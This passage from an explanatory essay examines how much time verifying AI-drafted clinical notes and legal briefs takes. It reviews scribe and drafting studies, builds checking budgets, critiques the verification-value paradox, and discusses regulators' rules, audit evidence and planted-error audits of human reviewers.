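In a survey, 177 clinicians who regularly used the scribe estimated that a typical note took 6.69 minutes before they had it and 4.72 minutes with it, a saving of about two minutes. They gave these estimates from memory, they had kept using the product, and some of the researchers work for its vendor. O'Kane and colleagues found that studies with financial ties to a product reported time savings more consistently than studies without them.

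Fuster-Casanovas, Vidal-Alaball and colleagues (2026) used a better timer in a Catalan primary care trial, *Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction*. Clinicians pressed a button when they began reviewing, so the time included reading. On average, review took 15.2% as long as the consultation, or about a minute and a half for a ten-minute consultation, and 26% of drafts needed no edits. But the researchers discarded reviews that lasted more than half as long as the consultation, assuming someone had misused the button. A doctor who read the whole transcript could easily have taken that long, so the average may exclude the most thorough reviews. The trial also lost most of its recordings of ordinary consultations, so it couldn't measure how much time was saved.

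In simulations that O'Kane and colleagues cite, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. That is nearly three times the Swedish median but not far above the Swedish mean of 3.8 minutes.

### Two studies in emergency departments

*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-assisted notes by 164 clinicians with notes the same clinicians had written without AI, in 14 emergency departments run by Inova, a health system in Virginia. The median editing time was 19.2 minutes with AI and 18.4 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet clinicians typed 722 fewer characters per AI-assisted note, about two and a half minutes of typing at an average speed.

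These results are compatible because the timer started only once a first draft existed, whether the scribe or the clinician had produced it. The study therefore shows that revising an AI draft takes about as long as revising one's own. The scribe may still save time, because the timer left out the writing it replaces. The researchers didn't assess accuracy or omissions, so it's unclear how much checking the 19 minutes included. Clinicians finished AI-assisted notes hours earlier, which should help anyone checking a note from memory.

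In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026) calculated times instead of measuring them, using 248 notes from a Melbourne hospital and assuming that doctors read 238 words a minute and type 52. Typing the final notes from scratch would have taken 17.4 hours. Generating, reading and editing the AI drafts would have taken 10.3 hours, a saving of 1.7 minutes per note. The calculation allows for one reading of the draft and no time for opening the transcript, and two more minutes of checking per note would have cancelled the saving.

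Most of the Melbourne doctors' edits added text. They added 18,140 words and deleted 2,274. According to software that compared the additions with the transcripts, 722 of the 872 additions (83%) contained information already in the transcript. But in the audit by Cohen and colleagues, only 14.9% of missing facts were in the transcript. Some of the Melbourne doctors dictated their examination findings to the scribe, which may explain part of the difference.

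### Drafted replies to patients

AI-drafted replies to patients' messages have saved little measurable time. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, describe two studies that timed doctors in live use. In one, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer replies. In the other, reading and writing times didn't change, although clinicians reported a lower workload and less exhaustion. They used only 20% of the drafts, so any time saved on those could have been too small to show in the average.

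*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), a Dartmouth study, estimated from the text alone how much editing AI drafts would need. Software compared each draft with a clinician's reply to the same message. It counted what the clinician would have to add and delete to turn the draft into that reply, and combined the counts into one score. By that score, the best models would reduce editing by 25% to 26%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's drafts covered 43% of what the clinicians wrote, but only 20% of the draft text matched anything in their replies.

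The score counts every difference as an edit, which is too strict, because a doctor may be content to send a reply they wouldn't have written. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another clinician, editing fell by only 24%. The low score for AI drafts therefore partly reflects how differently doctors write.

Some differences between AI drafts and clinicians' replies matter. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special instructions did so in 2%. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux had constant nausea. The AI draft suggested a change of diet, but the physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

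According to Dartmouth's press release, doctors may spend longer editing a draft than they would writing the reply. This is conjecture, because the researchers didn't time anyone and no doctor in the study used the drafts with live messages. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, says colleagues save about 25% of their time on short messages. He guesses that drafts will help substantially only when doctors have to edit less than 30% of the text.

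### A budget for 20 clinical notes

None of these studies timed a full comparison of a draft with its source, so the times here are estimates for a clinic day with 20 ten-minute consultations. The reading and correction times are based on the Melbourne figures. The other assumptions are a 170-word draft, a 1,500-word transcript, one minute to list the essential facts and find them in the draft, and one minute to check the high-risk fields against the transcript.

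| Minutes per note | Read-through | High-risk fields | Full transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the draft | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| List essential facts and find them in the draft | – | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Check high-risk fields against the transcript | – | 1.0 | Included below |
| Read the whole transcript | – | – | 6.3 |
| Correct the note | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| **Total per note** | **2.3** | **4.3** | **9.6** |
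| **Total for 20 notes** | **46 min** | **86 min** | **192 min** |

Writing 20 notes unaided would take 84 minutes at the Melbourne estimate of 4.2 minutes each, or 134 minutes at the Swedish estimate of 6.7. The Melbourne estimate is probably too low, since it covers typing but not thinking, and the Swedish one is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how long they spend on paperwork.

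| Time saved over the day | Read-through | High-risk fields | Full transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| If a note takes 4.2 minutes to write | 38 min | −2 min | −108 min |
| If a note takes 6.7 minutes to write | 88 min | 48 min | −58 min |

By either estimate, reading every transcript takes more time than the scribe saves. Checking the high-risk fields breaks even under one estimate and saves most of an hour under the other. It takes 40 minutes a day more than a read-through. If five of the 20 drafts contain a real error, in line with the earlier estimate of at least one in four, that is eight extra minutes of checking for each flawed note.

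A doctor could also check the high-risk fields in all 20 notes and read the full transcript for the two most complicated consultations. That would take about 97 minutes.

### A budget for a brief with 40 authorities

The times in this budget are assumptions, not measurements. A lawyer can replace them by timing the first five authorities in a real brief.

| Check | Assumed time | Total for the brief | Running total |
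|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the citation and match the names | 1 min each | 40 min | 40 min |
| Find the quotation and the cited page | 3 min each | 2 h | 2 h 40 min |
| Read enough to confirm what the court decided | 10 min each | 6 h 40 min | 9 h 20 min |
| Check the later history | 1 min each | 40 min | 10 h |
| Search for missing authority | 30 min for each of four issues | 2 h | 12 h |

The first four checks take a total of 15 minutes per authority. In Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, lawyer Stephen Embry similarly guesses that verifying 25 citations could take eight hours, or about 19 minutes each.

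If reading and correcting the draft takes another three hours, the AI tool saves time only when the lawyer would need more than 15 hours to research and write the brief unaided, which is quite possible for a brief with 40 authorities. A lawyer who stopped after the check in the first row would appear to save more than 11 hours, but would have found only the invented cases and mismatched names.

### The verification-value paradox

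In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Joshua Yuvaraj (2025), a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, defines the net value of AI to lawyers as the gain in efficiency minus the cost of verification. The paradox, he argues, is that the need to verify rises along with the efficiency, so the net value is often negligible.

Yuvaraj (2025), in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, calls this a hypothesis and reasons that the more lawyers trust AI, the more its mistakes harm clients and the more important it is to check the output.

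That is a good reason to check thoroughly, but it doesn't show that checking takes longer as the tool gets faster. If a new model drafts the brief in one minute instead of ten, the 40 authorities still take 12 hours to check. Checking time grows only if the lawyer uses the extra speed to file more briefs or cite more cases. Checking does limit the time saved, because once drafting takes almost no time, a faster model saves almost nothing more.

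*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique on the Canadian legal website Slaw, objects that Yuvaraj has no time-and-motion data. It also argues that editing is faster than writing and that lawyers verify everything anyway, including memos from junior colleagues. The last point affects the formula because a lawyer who researches a brief unaided also has to read the cases, so those hours should be counted both with and without AI. AI adds only the time the lawyer spends on cases that turn out to be invented or unsuitable, and on searching again for what the draft left out. But the critique gives no timings to support its own claim that editing is faster.

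A reader who replied to the critique says that an invented case can take a long time to rule out, because the lawyer keeps looking for something that doesn't exist. Citation lookup tools have weakened this argument. The same reader says that lawyers also have to look for what the AI left out. Software has done much less to reduce that work.

The paradox is most convincing where the reviewer has to go through the whole source. The clinic budget shows this for full transcripts, and a caseworker who must read an entire asylum interview faces the same problem, although the Home Office pilot reported saving 23 minutes. Even the quicker check in the clinic budget adds two minutes per note, about as much as the Swedish clinicians thought they were saving. If they weren't already doing such a check, adding it would use up the whole saving.

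It is weaker in three situations:

- **Checking is much quicker than writing.** A lawyer can compare a table of contract terms with the quoted clauses faster than they could find the clauses and build the table. This doesn't apply to the rows that say "not found".
- **Links shorten the search.** Suppose a note has 15 statements, and each takes 30 seconds to find in the transcript and 10 seconds to read. The support check then takes 10 minutes. If links cut the search to 5 seconds, it takes less than 4. The coverage check takes as long as before.
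- **Software does the first pass.** OmitEHR takes under 20 seconds to pick out possible omissions from a hospital record that might take hours to read. The doctor then has only a short list to review.

For legal citations, software is most reliable at the quickest check, which is looking up the authorities. Looking up all 40 takes 40 minutes of the 12 hours, or about 6%. Confirming what the courts decided takes more than half, and the tools are still unreliable at that. An agent that flags doubtful holdings can help a lawyer decide which cases to read first, but a lawyer who reads only those saves time by checking less thoroughly.

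Yuvaraj is right that estimates of the time AI saves are too high when they leave out checking. But "often negligible" goes too far as a general rule, because the result depends on the task, the tools and how much the lawyer would have had to read anyway.

### What to check first

A reviewer without time for everything should start where a minute of checking prevents the most harm. According to Williams, risk analysts consider how often a failure occurs, how severe it is and how likely someone is to catch it before it does damage. Adding the time the check takes gives a rough score:

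priority = chance of error × harm × chance that reading misses it / minutes to check

Here are four parts of a clinical note with invented values:

| Item | Chance of error | Harm (0–10) | Chance that reading misses it | Minutes | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies | 5% | 9 | 90% | 0.3 | 1.35 |
| Medicines and doses | 6% | 8 | 80% | 0.5 | 0.77 |
| Examination findings | 7% | 4 | 40% | 0.3 | 0.37 |
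| Details of social history | 10% | 1 | 80% | 0.5 | 0.16 |

The social history is the most likely to be wrong but comes last in the checking order, because an error there does little harm. Examination findings rank below medicines partly because a doctor may notice an invented examination just by reading the note. A department could agree on an order once and use it for every note, so nobody needs to calculate scores during a clinic. For dental notes, O'Kane and colleagues suggest checking the tooth and side, diagnosis, consent, medication, units and the warnings given to the patient.

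When checks follow a fixed order, nobody ever checks the items at the bottom. Comparing one randomly chosen note a day with its full transcript would add about five minutes to the clinic's checking time and might reveal a type of error that the order had ranked too low.

Checks for problems that reading can't reveal should come before editing. For a clinical note, that means listing the essential facts before opening the draft. For a brief, it means searching for controlling authority early, because a missing statute may change the argument and make some of the citations unnecessary.

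Suppose the lawyer with 40 authorities has only four hours. Software could look up all the citations in about 10 minutes. The lawyer could then spend an hour searching for missing authority on the two issues most likely to decide the case. That leaves time to check 12 authorities properly at 14 minutes each, starting with those that the argument can't do without. The total is 238 minutes, and the lawyer should record what remains:

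> Software found all 40 cases and matched the names. I checked quotations, holdings and later history for the 12 authorities in Parts I and II. I searched for missing authority only on notice and waiver. Nobody has opened the other 28 decisions.

A colleague who takes over can begin with the 28 unchecked citations. If nobody has time to read the sources, the lawyer should cut those citations from the brief, along with the sentences that depend on them, because the duty to verify a citation still applies when the deadline is close.

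A doctor who is short of time can't remove the allergy section, but can limit it to what is known. If the recording was unclear and the patient has gone home, the doctor can write "allergies not confirmed" so that the next prescriber knows to ask. A prescriber who reads "no known allergies" may assume that someone already has.

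## How to judge whether a draft was checked

A supervisor, auditor, regulator or court usually sees only the signed document. To judge whether the signer compared the draft with its source, they need to know what the rules required and what each piece of evidence from the review can prove.

### What the rules require of lawyers

Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, the amount of checking needed depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who checks less because of earlier testing should be able to show that testing to an auditor, and it should have covered the same kind of task. Williams imagines a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarize short documents and then has it draft arguments from a large set of long ones. Her experience is a poor guide to the new task. The tool may also have changed under the same name since she tested it.

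The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) sets out Part 161, which includes a model rule. Under that rule, a signature certifies that the signer carefully reviewed the paper and that it contains no fabricated material. A court can look for fabrications by checking the citations, but finding none doesn't show that anyone reviewed the paper, because an unreviewed paper may also have none. Part 161 also says that courts should not require lawyers to disclose their use of AI, so a judge may not know which papers began as AI drafts.

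The model rule doesn't mention omissions. According to Mondaq's *The More Things Change the More They Stay the Same*, the committee that proposed it described the existing duty as ensuring the accuracy and reliability of "all statements made therein", which doesn't cover a controlling decision that the draft leaves out. Lawyers' conduct rules partly fill this gap by requiring lawyers to disclose controlling authority they know of that goes against their client. A lawyer who never searched for such authority has nothing to disclose, but may have breached the separate duty of competence.

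### What medical regulators require

Some medical regulators mention completeness. In New South Wales, the Health Professional Councils Authority's *Why AI scribes still need human oversight* (2025) tells doctors to check the scribe's record every time for accuracy, completeness and hallucinations. CPSO, Ontario's medical regulator, also requires a review for "accuracy and completeness".

Neither explains how to check completeness. The Australian guidance lists fabricated information, misheard medicines and confused symptoms as examples of errors, all of which are visible in the note. The gaps it describes are things the scribe never received, such as body language and test results. It gives no example of the scribe leaving out something the patient said.

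Local instructions can be narrower. The review step in UTHealth Houston's *Introducing*, a guide to AI scribes, tells clinicians to read the whole note, edit it for accuracy and remove fabricated elements, but doesn't tell them to add missing facts. By contrast, an optional sample declaration from CGS Medicare, a US Medicare contractor, states that a record is "true, accurate and complete" and warns of liability for omissions. It isn't specific to AI.

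Fabrications are easier to prohibit than omissions because anyone can later point to a fabrication in the draft. A useful rule against omissions would have to specify which facts are important enough to require, or at least who decides.

### What a signature and its timing prove

A signature on a draft shows only who is responsible for it. In the American Medical Association's *Using health AI in the exam room*, a physician says the signer is "100%" responsible.

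The time of a signature can show that no review took place. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, doesn't accept a system in which a doctor signs an entry they cannot yet review, for example because nobody has transcribed it. A doctor may also sign too soon to have read the whole note. At 238 words a minute, the reading speed Akhlaghi and colleagues assumed, a 170-word note takes about 43 seconds to read. A doctor who signed it ten seconds after it first appeared almost certainly didn't read it all.

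A long time with the draft open is much weaker evidence that someone did check. The draft may stay open while the doctor sees another patient, and a doctor can spend four minutes reading it carefully without consulting the transcript.

### What edits prove

An unedited draft may be correct. If one draft in four contains a real error, a reviewer who corrects every error and changes nothing else will sign 75 of every 100 drafts unedited. A doctor who changes "pain" to "myalgia" and "right arm" to "R arm" in all 100 will have a higher edit rate, even if they miss every error. For the same reason, neither the 37% of Swedish notes without a recorded edit nor the wide range of edit shares at UC Davis shows who was careless. Williams likewise notes that a high acceptance rate can mean a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer.

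To judge whether a draft was checked, it is more useful to look at what was changed than at how much. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 713 edits in 200 notes at the University of California, Irvine. Of these edits, 40.0% involved tests or orders, 30.3% symptoms and 27.3% medication, while 11.6% changed terminology and 7.2% changed tone or certainty. (One edit could fall into several categories.) Most of the edits were therefore more than cosmetic. But the researchers selected only notes with edits, and they compared drafts with final versions, not with what people had said, so we can't tell from their results how many errors the clinicians missed.

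Even an edit to a note's clinical content doesn't prove that the doctor compared the note with its source. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 visits documented with a commercial AI scribe. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one addition that the model's inputs don't support. These additions may be correct, since the doctor may have felt a swelling or read a test result that the scribe never received. But the doctor can't have found them by comparing the note with the transcript.

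Among edits, the best evidence of checking is a correction that matches the source on a point a reader would not have questioned. In the earlier example of the telephone consultation, changing seven days of nitrofurantoin to three suggests that the doctor opened the transcript or remembered the prescription.

How much clinicians edit a note also depends on who might read it later. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, those who faced more scrutiny over billing and legal liability reported working harder to correct errors and restore missing details.

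### Logs, source tables and rechecks

A log of opened sources is better evidence that a draft was not checked than that it was. If the only copy of a transcript is in the scribe's software and nobody opened it, nobody compared the note with it. For a brief, a missing entry is less conclusive, because the lawyer may have used another database or a printed copy. Someone can also open a source and still miss errors, as the lawyers in *Concord* did when they opened the cited article but didn't notice that the citation's title and authors were invented.

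Courts often can't see such logs. Williams cites a New York judge who concluded that courts currently have only evidence of process, such as draft histories, metadata and prompts. Even this evidence may be unavailable. Williams also cites a New York ruling that conditionally protected a litigant's prompts because they were part of preparing for trial.

A table that ties each statement to a passage is stronger evidence because an auditor can pick five rows, open the passages and see whether they support the draft. The auditor has to open the sources because a language model can also produce a convincing table. The table documents only the support check. A list of important facts or legal questions, with the place where the draft deals with each, would be evidence of a coverage check. For a clinical note, a timestamp should show that the doctor made the list before opening the draft.

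An independent recheck of signed documents measures the errors that remain. NHS England expects organizations to audit clinical documentation continually and to collect their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. The recheck should use a random sample. In *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) warn that someone who checks only the first few paragraphs of a brief may relax just before a fabrication appears. They base this on a highly simplified model of a language model, but a random sample avoids the problem whether or not they are right.

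If a recheck of 50 notes finds no errors, the true share of flawed notes could still be about 6%. A clean result also doesn't show that the reviewers did anything, because the drafts may have been good to begin with. The auditor needs the original drafts as well to tell whether review removed any errors. If 50 drafts contained 20 errors and the signed versions still contain 12 of them, review removed eight, or 40%.

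### A planted-error audit

Auditors can plant errors to measure what reviewers catch, without first having to find every natural error. In a hypothetical audit, ten doctors each review 16 notes from simulated consultations, with the transcripts available. The auditors first correct every note against its transcript. They then add one fabrication to each of four notes and remove one fact from each of another four, deleting it everywhere it appears in the note. They make no further changes to the other eight.

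| Planted error | Number | Caught | Recall | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 40 | 28 | 70% | 55% to 82% |
| Omission | 40 | 12 | 30% | 18% to 45% |

The confidence interval shows how much the result could owe to chance. If the auditors repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true recall. This version, called the Wilson interval, suits small samples:

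(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share caught, *n* is the number of planted errors and *z* is 1.96. For omissions:

(0.30 + 0.048 ± 0.150) / 1.096 ≈ 0.18 to 0.45

The formula treats the 40 results as independent, but each doctor supplied four of them, and some doctors are more careful than others. With moderate clustering, the 40 results might provide only as much information as 25 independent ones, which would widen the interval to between 16% and 50%.

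The department can conclude that its doctors miss at least about half of the planted omissions. If 15 of every 100 real drafts have an important omission, and real omissions are as easy to catch as planted ones, about ten of those 15 would still have one after review. The audit can't rank the doctors, because one who caught four of eight planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from 22% to 78%.

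Doctors probably catch fewer errors in daily work than these rates suggest. In the test, they know they are being tested, and half of the notes contain errors, which makes errors easier to catch because people catch more when errors are common. Planting an error in only one note in ten would be more realistic, but testing the same 80 errors would then take 800 notes. The results will also become outdated if clinicians become less careful, a risk that a Texas medical liability insurer has raised, according to Healthcare Dive.

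### Keeping planted errors away from patients and courts

Biro and colleagues could plant errors safely because their patients were fictitious. In a live record, a doctor who missed a planted omission might sign a note that left out a real allergy, and a colleague could prescribe the drug that causes it before the auditors put the allergy back. Software could hold the note back until someone restored the allergy, but the doctor might already have acted on the incomplete version. The small gain in realism doesn't justify that risk when a hospital can use simulated consultations in a separate system.

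A law firm can likewise use a closed case, but it needs the client's permission if the reviewers would not otherwise have access to the file. It should never plant a false citation in a brief it is about to file. If the reviewers missed the citation and the person who planted it failed to remove it, the firm would have deliberately created a false statement to a court. The firm also should not bill a client for the hours its lawyers spend on the exercise.

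Reviewers are also entitled to fair treatment. The institution can announce that it will run such audits without saying which documents contain errors. It should agree beforehand not to punish anyone over the results, which are too imprecise to justify punishment.

### Are the rules a substitute for evidence?

Williams argues that legal institutions rely on procedure because they lack evidence about how often AI tools fail and how often people notice the failures. Policies, training and certificates are easy to audit, but they can create an illusion of diligence. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a firm had a written policy requiring lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one of its lawyers still filed documents containing hallucinations. The court ordered that lawyer to attend training.

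The best reply is that courts can't wait for error rates to be measured before setting duties. Invented cases were already reaching judges, and the New York committee saw its proposal as applying existing duties. A lawyer should open every cited decision whether the tool invents one in ten or one in a thousand.

That reply works for Part 161's ban on fabrications, but less well for Opinion 512, because its permission to check less makes sense only if someone knows how often the tool fails at the task and how often reviewers catch the failures. Duties to check for completeness have a similar weakness, because a doctor can follow them sincerely and still miss most omissions.

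Williams notes that for more than a decade, courts have accepted software that sorts documents for disclosure in lawsuits, because lawyers can measure its recall on a labelled sample. He doubts that this method would work for AI drafts, since each draft is unique. But reviewers see many drafts, so a firm or hospital can plant errors in some of them and estimate what share reviewers catch, even if it can't estimate the error rate of a particular brief.

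According to the New York State Bar Association's *AI and the Courts*, it remains unsettled how courts will enforce the existing duties. For now, an institution that wants to show its reviewers did more than sign the draft has to keep its own record.

### A minimum record

The record should identify the source, the passages the reviewer compared and anything left unchecked. The institution should also save the original AI draft, with the name and version of the tool, and keep the source long enough for someone to recheck a sample. Software can log most timestamps automatically.

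For the telephone consultation described earlier, the doctor's record could be this short:

> At 10:41, before opening the draft, I listed the trimethoprim reaction, the kidney result, three days of nitrofurantoin, and when to call back. At 10:42, I opened the draft and compared its medicines, allergies, examination and follow-up with the transcript. I added the trimethoprim reaction (transcript, 4:00) and the kidney result (chart), changed the nitrofurantoin course from seven days to three (6:40), deleted the examination (5:30), and changed the sample from "sent" to "due tomorrow" (7:50). I signed at 10:46 without reading the rest of the transcript.

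For a brief, each authority needs its own row. These are the entries for the two real decisions on waiver in the invented tenant's case:

| Authority | Who opened it, and when | What the cited page supports | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ortega*, at 93 | Associate, 3 June | Accepting late rent may waive strict performance if the tenant relied on it | Still good law |
| *Dunmore*, at 23 | Associate, 3 June | A clause in the lease can prevent the waiver | Still good law |

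The table can't show a search for missing law, so the lawyer adds a note:

> I searched the state's statutes for notice requirements before eviction and found the 2021 statute. I also searched this court's decisions since 2015 for "late rent" and "waiver" and found no further controlling authority. I did not search for local housing rules.
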